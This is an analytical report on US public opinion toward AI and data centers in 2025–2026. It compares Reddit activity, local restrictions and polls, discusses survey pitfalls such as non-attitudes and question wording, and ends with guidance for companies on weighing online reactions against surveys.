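The most direct evidence on online activity comes from *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), in which Koyama, Chen and Saxena used a language model to classify the stance of 798 Reddit posts about data centers, the latest from January 2026. The model labeled 246 posts as against data centers, 96 as in favor and the rest as neither. Opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as supportive ones.

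Of the Reddit posts that took a side, 72% were against data centers. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, 72% of the voters who took a side on a local data center were also opposed, up from 59% in December. The posts span more than a decade, so their average can't show whether Reddit was a few months ahead of voters. Some of the posts are also about projects in Canada. The researchers count a post as hostile even if it only passes on news that a town has rejected a data center, and such a post can't give early warning of the rejection.

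Koyama and colleagues call their results "leading indicators". They found that the weekly gap between the numbers of hostile and favorable posts widened over 86 weeks, but such a gap widens whenever people post more. If Reddit had 26 hostile posts and 10 favorable ones in one month, and 260 and 100 in another, the gap would grow from 16 to 160 with no change in the balance of opinion.

The number of posts jumped in 2025, but Google searches for "data center" jumped at about the same time. Much of the engagement also followed the news. The five phrases that attracted the most votes and comments in hostile posts came from three news stories: Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause in construction, a Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and the IBM chief executive's doubts that spending on AI data centers would pay off.

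Participation skew may have been fairly small in this dispute. In May 2026, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 40% of adults would consider signing a petition against a local data center, while fewer than 10% would act in support of one. In Heatmap's poll that month, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. If the true figure for action in support is close to 10%, opponents were only slightly more willing to act than supporters, and most of the gap reflects their larger numbers. Far fewer people would probably act than said they would consider it.

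#### News, prices and politicians

Voters were already evenly split on data centers in Heatmap's August 2025 poll, before most of the national coverage. Data Center Watch says opposition became a national story in the second half of that year, and NBC, *Wired* and *The Hill* were covering its findings by November.

In 43 of the 236 counties with a local news outlet that Miklian checked, the outlet had reported on a dispute over data centers before anyone announced a project in the county. The median lead was ten months, although some of these articles were about disputes elsewhere. Residents had taken action by the month of the announcement in 22 of 95 counties where the press had covered the project, compared with 9 of 96 where it had not. Coverage may mobilize people, or protests may be more likely to leave a record where there is a newspaper to report them.

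These causes are hard to separate in Waterloo, Iowa. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused applications for data centers, and seven weeks later Waterloo's city council adopted a pause too. But Waterloo's residents had been pressing for a pause since they learned that the city had offered a developer land for a dollar and tax breaks.

Electricity prices are another possible cause of the opposition. Embold's chief executive, Mike Greenfield, told Pluribus News that the opposition is "mostly about energy costs" and that people link data centers to high prices "rightly or wrongly". Prices have risen sharply in some neighborhoods with many data centers, but in most of the country, data centers' effect on prices has probably been small compared with that of storm damage and utilities' other spending, as Bove (2026) explains in *Tech companies dealing with data center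 protests locally*.

Rising utility bills may have added to the opposition even where data centers had little to do with them. The largest rise in opposition that Heatmap measured, 20 points, came between February and May 2026. The war with Iran started at the end of February, and by April, 80% of voters told Global Strategy Group that their utility costs were going up. Those voters blamed the price of oil and gas most. Still, people who are already worried about their bills can easily come to dislike a new building that uses as much electricity as a city.

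Prominent politicians mostly followed public opinion. Sanders called for a national pause in mid-December 2025, days after Change Research had found 52% of voters opposed to a local data center. According to Alexander, *The New York Times* concluded in August 2026 that politicians lagged behind the public, and the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the movement "bottom up" and "organic". By then a Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan supported a one-year moratorium, and each candidate for governor of Pennsylvania was running advertisements accusing the other of favoring data centers.

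Republican voters have turned against data centers even though Trump has promoted them and attacked communities that refuse them (TechRadar, 2026). By August 2026, opponents outnumbered supporters among Republicans by 43 points in Heatmap's poll. This does not fit well with Zaller's theory that attentive voters adopt the positions of their party's leaders. The theory fits the difference between the parties better, since opposition in Politico's polls rose by 20 points among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and by 7 points among Trump voters.

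Most local bans came later still. Of the 603 restrictions Miklian counts by October 2026, 11 date from before 2025, 58 from 2025 and 534 from 2026. More than half of the 445 counties with a restriction had no data center project on record, so officials there were acting on what they had heard from elsewhere or expected to happen. AI was not yet a leading concern for most voters when the wave of restrictions began. In March 2026 it ranked 30th in importance among 40 issues, though it was rising faster than any other, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026).

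Data center restrictions spread more often between counties where the same opposition group was active. Miklian observed 202 months in which a county shared a group with a non-neighboring county that had just adopted a restriction. The county adopted its own restriction in 14 of those months, or 7%, compared with a usual rate of about one month in 900. After Miklian accounted for state, month and other differences, the estimated effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

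Global Strategy Group found more opposition to data centers in rural counties with a disputed project, as would be expected if local campaigns persuaded people. In those counties, 46% of voters had an unfavorable view of data centers, compared with 35% nationally. Voters in cities and suburbs with a disputed project had views similar to those of other voters. The rural difference may also exist because projects are more likely to cause disputes where people already dislike them.

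The evidence shows that local organizing came before majority opposition, but it cannot establish that online activity did too, or that either caused the change in opinion. Establishing those claims would require monthly counts of posts from particular counties and surveys of the same counties from before 2025, and nobody seems to have collected both.

### Are people rejecting the buildings or AI?

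Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that many opponents have no data center nearby and see data centers as the embodiment of AI, saying "What they oppose is AI." The same article reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data center. But that figure seems to count only people who know for certain that there is one nearby, and about 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. Pew Research Center found that living near a data center makes little difference to people's opinions of data centers, so most opponents are not complaining about noise they can hear.

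Opponents of data centers rarely give AI as their reason, however. In a Fox News poll from July 2026, they named energy and water far more often than dislike of AI. A Gallup poll from March 2026 gave a similar result, according to The Washington Times (2026). In that poll, 50% of opponents mentioned the effect on local resources, 22% quality of life and 20% the cost of living, while 14% expressed negative views of AI in general.

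The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The results suggest that people judge the other three by their advantages and drawbacks, but judge data centers as a proxy for the AI industry. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that when people were asked in June 2026 to explain their view in their own words, opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment". However, people can be mistaken about their reasons, or give the ones they have heard most often.

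By contrast, the Harvard Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that Americans surveyed in November 2025 judged data centers much like other large projects. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. Whether people believed a data center would improve or harm local quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices.

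But that comparison included only prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. It left out attitudes to AI, so it could not have shown that they mattered. "Quality of life" is also so broad that someone who dislikes a project for any reason will probably say it would make life worse.

The two studies are also more than half a year apart, and what people associate with data centers may have changed in between. In the Harvard survey, data centers were only a little less popular than warehouses. In a more recent poll that Public First conducted with the think tank ITIF, they came last of ten kinds of local development, with 26% in support and 46% opposed, while 44% supported a warehouse and 23% opposed one. A warehouse can bring more traffic than a data center, although it uses far less power and water.

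Annenberg's surveys provide the best test of whether a growing dislike of AI caused the rise in opposition to data centers, and they indicate that it didn't between the spring and summer of 2026. In that period, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. Demand for more regulation of AI didn't change either.

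Annenberg also found that opposition was nearly the same among people who never used AI (64%) and people who used it often (60%), although 54% of the first group and 29% of the second expected AI to harm the country. This shows that views of AI don't fully explain the opposition, but they could still have a moderate effect. If expecting harm from AI made a person 20 points more likely to oppose a data center, the 25-point difference between the groups in expecting harm would produce a difference of about 5 points in opposition (20% of 25), close to the observed 4.

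Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. This fits Annenberg's results if people who already distrusted AI only gradually came to associate it with data centers. Opposition to data centers would then rise without anyone thinking worse of AI. It should also rise fastest among people who distrust AI most, but nobody has published that comparison.

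A wording experiment by Change Research gives this idea little support. In April 2026, some voters read that data centers power technologies such as AI, while others read a description that didn't mention AI. Of those who read about AI, 55% opposed building data centers nationally, compared with 51% of the others. Opposition to local construction was almost the same in both groups. Perhaps most voters already knew that data centers power AI, so the mention told them nothing new. If so, the same experiment would have been more informative in early 2025.

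The simplest explanation for all of this is that distrust of AI made people unwilling to accept downsides they might have tolerated from a car factory, and worries about bills and water then gave them a reason to object. The pollster Charles Franklin told Pluribus News that data centers also had "very active opponents" and no visible defenders, at least in Wisconsin. He said one-sided messages change opinion much more than two-sided ones.

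### Concern about AI itself

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down Pew Research Center's trend on AI in daily life by age.

| Year | More excited, all adults (%) | More concerned, all adults (%) | 18–29 (%) | 30–49 (%) | 50–64 (%) | 65+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
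| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

*The last four columns show the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited. Other respondents were equally concerned and excited or gave no answer.*

The overall figure has hardly moved since the summer of 2023, but concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12. The youngest adults went from the least concerned group in 2024 to the second most concerned in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

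Democrats have also replaced Republicans as the party more worried about AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025, the parties were nearly even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned (Pew Research Center, 2025). In October 2026, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI bad for society. The size of the swing is uncertain because this was a different question, but Democrats were also more worried in other 2026 polls. In one, 40% of Democrats expected AI to hurt their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans (The Washington Times, 2026).

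The Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI probably contributed to this reversal by giving Republicans a reason to worry less and Democrats a reason to worry more. A forecaster who expected conservatives to lead the opposition because they were the more worried group in 2023 would have been wrong.

Polling in other countries suggests that general pessimism about AI is not enough to turn people against data centers. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that people in Canada, Australia and Great Britain are also relatively nervous about AI. But Public First, which also polls internationally, calls the strong opposition to data centers "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" and attributes much of the difference to Democrats.

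How well, then, did the online critics of 2022 to 2024 foresee all this? They were right about the direction of opinion on AI, but the public was already leaning their way. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT and months before the first protests about AI art, Americans who were more concerned than excited outnumbered the reverse by two to one. (Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question described AI slightly differently, but the 2022 result, with the current wording, was even more lopsided.)

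General concern jumped in 2023 but did not keep growing over the next three years. The posts better predicted the opinions of young adults, who turned negative later than everyone else. But fear for their jobs explains that shift at least as well as anything they read online.

The critics' record on data centers is harder to judge. In Koyama and colleagues' collection, phrases about water use did not stand out until 2025, although people had long discussed energy and climate change. As late as March 2025, 65% of voters supported building data centers across the country and 14% opposed it. Someone who inferred from the anger at AI in 2024 that Americans would soon refuse to live near data centers would have seemed wrong in March 2025 but right by the following spring.

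## What surveys miss: unsettled answers, question wording and actual use

The March 2025 poll that found wide support for data centers may well have been accurate, even though 13 months later a majority opposed building them. Most voters had heard little about data centers at the time of that poll. A representative survey can correctly record what people say on a given day even if many of them have never thought about the subject.

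### Answers from people who have no opinion

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who had no view before being asked. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in the 1960s, after studying interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

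Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, explains why Converse didn't think these people had changed their minds. The national totals had hardly moved, so the switches in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Real changes of mind should also add up over time, but answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart.

Converse proposed instead that some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else picked an answer at random each time. If $s$ is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

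$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

If 65% of respondents gave the same answer twice, and guessers repeat their answer half the time, then the share with real opinions, $s$, must be 30%, and the other 70% were guessing. The guessers who happened to repeat their answer would make up 35% of respondents, more than the 30% with real opinions.

The model can also be tested. If it is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. The answers fitted this prediction almost perfectly on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. They fitted less well on other questions, where Converse thought a few people really had changed their minds.

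Critics such as Christopher Achen blamed vague questions for the changes in people's answers. Someone with a stable opinion can answer a vague question differently on different days, depending on how they understand it. Smith thinks there is no sharp line between having an opinion and not having one, and that many people are somewhere in between.

Asking about something that doesn't exist makes it easier to show that people answer survey questions without having an opinion. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. A third of them took a side. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019).

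Later polls got similar results. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reports that 18% of people in a British YouGov poll gave a view on the same imaginary act. After Russia occupied Crimea, HuffPost found that 24% of Americans took a side on a "Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act of 2005", which it had made up. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public gave opinions on policy issues that didn't exist.

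These answers aren't all random. Smith describes an experiment with a real but very obscure bill about regulating banks, the Monetary Control Act. Many people supported it because they wanted lower inflation and guessed from the name that the bill would help. Their answers therefore reflected their general views rather than their views on bank regulation.

Non-attitudes are probably most common for new technologies, because few people have had reason to form a view. Respondents without one have to guess from the name, from how they feel about technology companies, or from whatever description the pollster reads out. Most Europeans who judged nanotechnology in 2005, for example, had just heard a list of its attractive uses. Pollsters can reduce the problem by offering "don't know" as an answer, which typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. When a 1978 survey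 asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were, 22% said they didn't know if the interviewer mentioned that option, compared with under 5% if the interviewer didn't.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that only a minority of Americans' opinions about AI are non-attitudes. In two interviews about four months apart, 1,241 people said whether they thought AI would be good or bad for the country, and their answers had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews. Converse's correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, but his interviews were two years apart and he used a statistic that tends to give lower values.

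The same people also reported how often they had used AI in the past month. Those answers had a correlation of 0.66 between interviews, so opinions about AI, at 0.64, were about as stable as people's reports of their own behavior. But the 0.64 leaves out the roughly one person in eight who gave no opinion in at least one interview. Opinions on local data centers were less stable, at 0.55, partly because many people turned against data centers between interviews.

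### What the wording changes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys on AI from 2026, all with random samples. Four used online panels recruited at random, and Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers. The table shows the three surveys for which Roser or the pollster gives both percentages, along with a second Pew question from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

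| Survey | Question | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52 | 9 | 39 |
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years? | 40 | 16 | 44 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the US over 10 years? | 39 | 18 | 43 |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good? | 55 | 34 | 11 |

The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 34%, mostly because the questions are worded differently. Many people choose a middle answer, such as "equally concerned and excited", when one is offered. Only 9% gave a positive answer in a fourth survey in Roser's comparison, by Gallup. The fifth, by Ipsos, asked how good or bad AI was for society, and 17% called it "extremely bad" while 2% called it "extremely good".

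More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so one badly written question is very unlikely to explain the negative majority among people who take a side. But the size of that majority depends heavily on wording. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's June survey and by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, so a company and its critics can each cite a sound survey that supports their position.

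Comparing these surveys probably gives the wrong idea of what people in the middle think, because the questions measure different things. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it. The comparisons also conflict. Quinnipiac's results are 16 points higher than Annenberg's on both sides, which would suggest that the middle group splits evenly when it has to choose. But they are 3 points higher than those in Pew's June survey on the negative side and 25 points higher on the positive side, which would suggest that nearly everyone in the middle leans positive.

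Some results hardly depend on which answers a survey offers. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% chose "not sure". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 64% called its development too fast in a survey where very few people gave no answer. The share content with the pace was higher in September (25% versus 19%), as was the share who found it too slow (8% versus 2%). If opinion didn't change between the surveys, the "not sure" option mainly attracted people who would otherwise have said the pace was fine or too slow.

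Answers to questions about how worried people are should be interpreted with more caution. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38% of people were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. But a person can choose "somewhat concerned" about almost any disaster a pollster mentions and not think of it again. The poll shows that few people dismiss the idea, but not how many would think of it unprompted or vote because of it.

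Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones. During the Crimea crisis, YouGov first asked some Americans whether Vladimir Putin's actions resembled Hitler's and whether inaction would be "appeasement". HuffPost reports that 29% of this group wanted the United States to get involved, compared with 21% of people who hadn't seen the two questions. A poll that asks about job losses and deepfakes before asking for an overall view of AI could have a similar effect.

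### How far an opt-in poll can err

Roser left out opt-in polls because their errors can be much larger than any of these. He cites a widely reported opt-in poll from December 2023 in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The next month, Pew Research Center asked a random sample an identically worded question, and 3% agreed.

Respondents who say yes to everything probably caused most of the error. If 18% of the young people in the poll did so and the rest answered like Pew's sample, the poll would have found about 20%.

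The same 18% would distort the result less on a question where opinion is more divided. If 52% of people really agreed with a statement, the poll would show about 60%. Pew also notes that opt-in polls can do about as well as other methods at predicting elections. But respondents also err in ways other than saying yes. The same December poll found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, while Pew found 23% when it repeated the question.

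### Why an accurate survey can be a poor forecast

Even a perfect survey measures opinion only at the time people answer, and its margin of sampling error doesn't account for later changes in opinion.

A forecaster who always predicted that next year's answers would match this year's would have been within 2 points on general concern about AI every year from 2023 to 2026, but off by almost 40 points on local data centers between March 2025 and April 2026. The survey methods don't explain the difference. By 2023, most people had heard of ChatGPT and had some idea of what they thought about AI, but in early 2025 hardly anyone had needed an opinion on data centers.

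Opinions can also change when a political party takes a side. In the British poll about the imaginary act, Jones reports that Labour voters split almost evenly, with 12% for repeal and 11% against. Another group of Labour voters first read that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, and they opposed it by 24% to 10%. A third group read that some Labour politicians wanted repeal, and they supported it by 19% to 4%. The groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but in both of these groups a clear majority of those who gave a view took the same side.

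An act that doesn't exist is an extreme case, and Republican voters have turned against data centers despite Trump's support for them. On AI more broadly, though, Labow found that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. If one party made opposition to AI a central cause, some of the people who now give a middle answer would probably take a side.

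### More use and little approval

Opinion surveys can also mislead a forecaster about what people will do. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans' use of AI chatbots was growing substantially while their opinion of AI remained mostly negative.

| Year | Use ChatGPT (%) | Use any AI chatbot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | No figure |
| 2024 | 23 | 33 |
| 2025 | 34 | No figure |
| 2026 | 44 | 49 |

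Through 2025, Pew asked people whether they had *ever used* ChatGPT. In 2026 it changed the question and asked about other chatbots too, so the rise from 2025 to 2026 is less certain than the earlier ones. Still, the share of adults who said they had used ChatGPT had nearly doubled by 2025, before the question changed.

Question wording affects answers about use as much as answers about opinion. In February 2026, 49% of adults told Pew they used chatbots, while about 84% of Annenberg's respondents said they had "used or interacted with" AI in the past month. Annenberg's broader question presumably includes people who only read AI summaries above their search results. Pew found that 60% of adults read these summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

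Reported use doesn't always rise. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of people who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who said they hadn't used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Non-use rose most among people aged 65 and over, so students on summer vacation can't be the whole explanation. People may just have been less sure what counted as interacting with AI.

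Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and the youngest adults are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. But in Annenberg's summer survey, frequent users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, so the age pattern doesn't mean that using AI makes people dislike it. Young people are more negative for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, and use AI more anyway.

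### Facebook's News Feed

Facebook's News Feed is the best-known case of users protesting against something they went on to use. Until September 5, 2006, people had to visit their friends' profiles one by one to see what was new. That day, Facebook began collecting the updates on one page without warning, and many users felt it had exposed their private lives.

Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, started a protest group on Facebook. The Harvard Crimson reported that the group had 284,000 members when *Time* covered the revolt on September 6, and over 744,000 a few days later. Facebook had about 10 million users at the time, so roughly one in 13 had joined. A member of the News Feed team recalled that about 10% of users threatened to leave or boycott the site (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook’s Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*).

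Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologized and added privacy controls but kept the feed. About a month later, Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* reported that page views had risen by more than 40% in a month, after not growing earlier in 2006. Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed* reports that overall engagement doubled. By 2016, the feed was the core of a service with more than 1.5 billion users.

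The rise in page views doesn't prove that users had come to like the feed. Students had just returned to college, and Facebook opened to the general public later that September. The new privacy controls also addressed part of the complaint, which may be why some protesters stayed. But a forecaster who expected one user in ten to leave would have been badly wrong.

*Time* pointed out that joining the group took a click and less than a minute, while leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends who were still there. The feed probably also helped the protest grow by showing people which groups their friends had joined.

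### The boycott of ChatGPT

Leaving ChatGPT is easier, since other chatbots do much the same things. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide AI for the US military's classified networks, hours after the government blacklisted its rival Anthropic for refusing a similar deal. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete the app.

IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on February 28, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people normally delete the app. If one user in a thousand does so on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means that about four in a thousand did that day and the other 996 kept it.

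Other measures moved much less. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT's worldwide downloads fell by 4% on March 1 and by another 3% on March 2. The number of people using the app on March 2 was 3% higher than the day before. (March 2 was a Monday, and some people use ChatGPT only for work, so this doesn't show that the boycott had no effect.)

In early March, the campaign said that 1.5 million people had taken action, but Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that this included people who had only shared a message or registered on the website. By June, 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts ChatGPT's users at about 900 million a week and its paying subscribers at about 50 million. Even if everyone who pledged was a paying subscriber and cancelled, OpenAI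 would have lost about 1.4% of its subscribers.

The effect outlasted the first weekend. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Some of this increase occurred because more people had the app to delete, and stronger competition probably contributed.

Anthropic benefited most. Its chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). A week or two earlier, only 6% of American adults had been using Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Many of the people who left ChatGPT apparently chose another AI company over OpenAI, so counting the boycott as a rejection of AI would be a mistake.

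### Sales of works made with AI

Box office results and Deezer's streaming figures don't show whether people buy fewer games, songs or films once they learn that AI helped to make them. The two films that did well in 2024 despite complaints about AI images might have done better without the images. AI-made music gets a small share of Deezer's streams, but most new songs by unknown artists attract few listeners whoever made them. A proper test would offer the same work to similar buyers, with and without a label saying AI was involved, and compare their purchases. Asking people whether a label would put them off measures only what they expect to do, and Facebook's users wrongly predicted their own behavior.

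### Why people use what they dislike

One explanation for why people use AI despite their low opinion of it is that it is put in front of them. Many people who read AI summaries never asked for them and would have to scroll past to avoid them. If so, their low opinion won't reduce total use by much. It could still determine which company they pay, because people who feel no loyalty to a product will leave when a rival is just as convenient. A forecaster could then use opinion to predict one company's sales, but not total AI sales.

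Other people may use AI because an employer or a school expects them to. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, but did not find out how many had a choice. Pressure can't be the main explanation, though. About six in ten chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity, and only one in ten said they hurt it. Many also used them for fun or to look things up. Where pressure is the reason, workers' opinions are of little use for predicting sales, since the employer pays. They are more useful for predicting disputes over workplace rules and whether people will stop using AI when they change jobs or graduate.

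The explanation that best fits the surveys is that many people find AI useful for themselves but object to what it may do to everyone else. Americans were less negative about AI's effect on their own lives (31% negative, 23% positive) than about its effect on society (40% negative, 16% positive). In Annenberg's summer survey, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

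TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) quotes technology executive Cyrus Beschloss as saying of people who oppose data centers or AI in general that "they're using it". Most of them do use AI. Based on Annenberg's figures, about 78% of those who opposed a local data center had used it in the past month, as had about 71% of those who expected AI to harm the country.

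This is consistent, although TechSpot's headline calls it hypocrisy. One person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool, and the data center still gets built. A law would apply to everybody, so the same person can sensibly support it and keep the subscription, just as a driver can want stricter limits on exhaust fumes and keep driving.

If this explanation is right, negative opinion should predict support for rules much better than it predicts sales. It should also predict votes when the ballot question is about AI or data centers, as in the local votes of November 2026. Congressional elections are harder to forecast from it, because people who want AI regulated also care about prices, immigration and other issues, and many of them trust neither party to regulate it.

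## How an AI company or policy team can weigh online reactions against surveys

Negative opinion of AI predicts some outcomes much better than others, so a team should choose the outcome it wants to forecast before it looks at any posts. "Will there be a backlash?" is too vague. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 said they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same survey, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Someone who had predicted a backlash in 2025 could claim to have been right about opinion, but would have been wrong if they meant that use would fall.

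A usable forecast specifies a measure, a threshold, a place and a date, so that people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether it came true.

| Outcome | Example of a forecast | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | By the end of 2028, at least half of US adults oppose the technology in a named survey | Repeated representative surveys |
| Law | At least five US states restrict it by the end of 2028 | Organized groups, legislators' statements, polls on the specific measure |
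| Sales | More than 5% of subscribers cancel within three months of launch | Past cancellations, trials with real customers |
| Staff morale | At least a tenth of the team asks to leave the project within a year | Anonymous staff surveys, resignations |

A company's staff and customers can disagree about a new technology. Game developers turned sharply against generative AI while most players remained indifferent or mildly interested, so a studio that relied on a survey of players would have misjudged its own staff.

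To gauge public opinion on a bill, the team should look for a poll on the measure itself. VanderHart (2026) reports a poll in which two-thirds of Oregon voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, and nearly 75% opposed tax breaks for them. A legislator voting on the tax breaks learns more from the 75% figure than from any question about AI in general.

### Take the level from surveys and the complaints from posts

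The team then needs to know current opinion, and representative surveys are the best source despite their low response rates. *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* points out that election pollsters get responses from fewer than 10% of the people they contact, but that only a small fraction of a percent of people online discuss any given topic on a given day. If several good surveys exist, the team should compare them, as Roser did for AI, and record the range of results.

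Posts are more useful for finding out what to ask. Reveilhac, Steinmetz and Morselli (2022) reviewed 141 empirical papers from 2010 to 2020 that combined posts with surveys. The largest group, 48 papers, tried to use posts to predict social and political outcomes, mostly elections. Their results were inconclusive and on average less accurate than surveys. Another 32 used posts to learn something new about a subject, which is closer to what a company needs when it doesn't yet know what people dislike about its product.

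Someone has to read the posts, because software that scores their tone can get people's positions backwards. *The General Social Media Archive* (Wells, Page and colleagues, 2023) compared tweets with the General Social Survey, a long-running representative survey, on six issues. The results were broadly similar for marijuana, abortion and gay marriage. On gun control, the tweets were overwhelmingly negative, but most survey respondents with a view favored it. Many of the tweeters were probably upset about too little gun control. The software would also give a positive score to a tweet that cheerfully described owning guns and urged people to reject gun control. In the same way, it might count "So happy our town blocked the data center" as support for the data center.

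Once the team has a list of complaints, it can find out how widely people share them. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise that OpenAI took part in. A demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and they could both rank statements and submit their own. A company could start such an exercise with complaints from Reddit and see which ones a broader group ranks highly.

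A survey that lists the complaints may suggest them to respondents, so it should first ask for reasons in people's own words. Gallup (2026) asked people in March whether they favored a local data center, and in April asked an open-ended question about their reasons.

#### Using a language model as a pollster

It may eventually be possible to estimate the level of public opinion from posts too. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, had a language model read the profiles and recent posts of 1,054 X users in October 2024 and infer each person's age, sex, likely vote and other characteristics. To avoid finding only people who post about politics, Cerina searched for trending topics as well as the candidates' names. A statistical model then adjusted the results to match the population. The method correctly predicted the presidential winner in 50 of the 51 contests (the states plus Washington, D.C.).

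This is a good result, though someone who expected every state to vote as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right. Cerina also gave the language model each state's 2020 results. For a new technology, there are no past election results to give the model, and most people have never posted about it. The model would have to guess their views from their other posts, and in the study by Joseph and colleagues, human readers almost never recognized neutral people.

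### Repeat the questions and ask about other people

The team should then ask the same survey questions at fixed intervals, whether or not there is an outcry. Heatmap's data center polls are an example. The latest covered 2,045 voters, with a margin of sampling error of 2.3 points, according to NationofChange. If the May sample was about as large, the margin on the change between May and August was a little over 3 points, so the rise in opposition from 71% to 75% barely exceeded it. The 33-point rise over the whole year was far larger than sampling error could explain.

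Each survey should also measure how strongly people feel and how many are undecided. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reports that strong opposition was 55% in Heatmap's May poll. By August it had risen to 61%, while mild opposition had fallen slightly, so nearly all the movement was towards the stronger answer. In a study of how chatbots should behave, OpenAI had people rate each possible feature of a response from −10 to 10. The sign showed which side they were on, and the size showed how much they cared. A count of angry posts mixes the two together. The undecided share shows how far opinion could still move.

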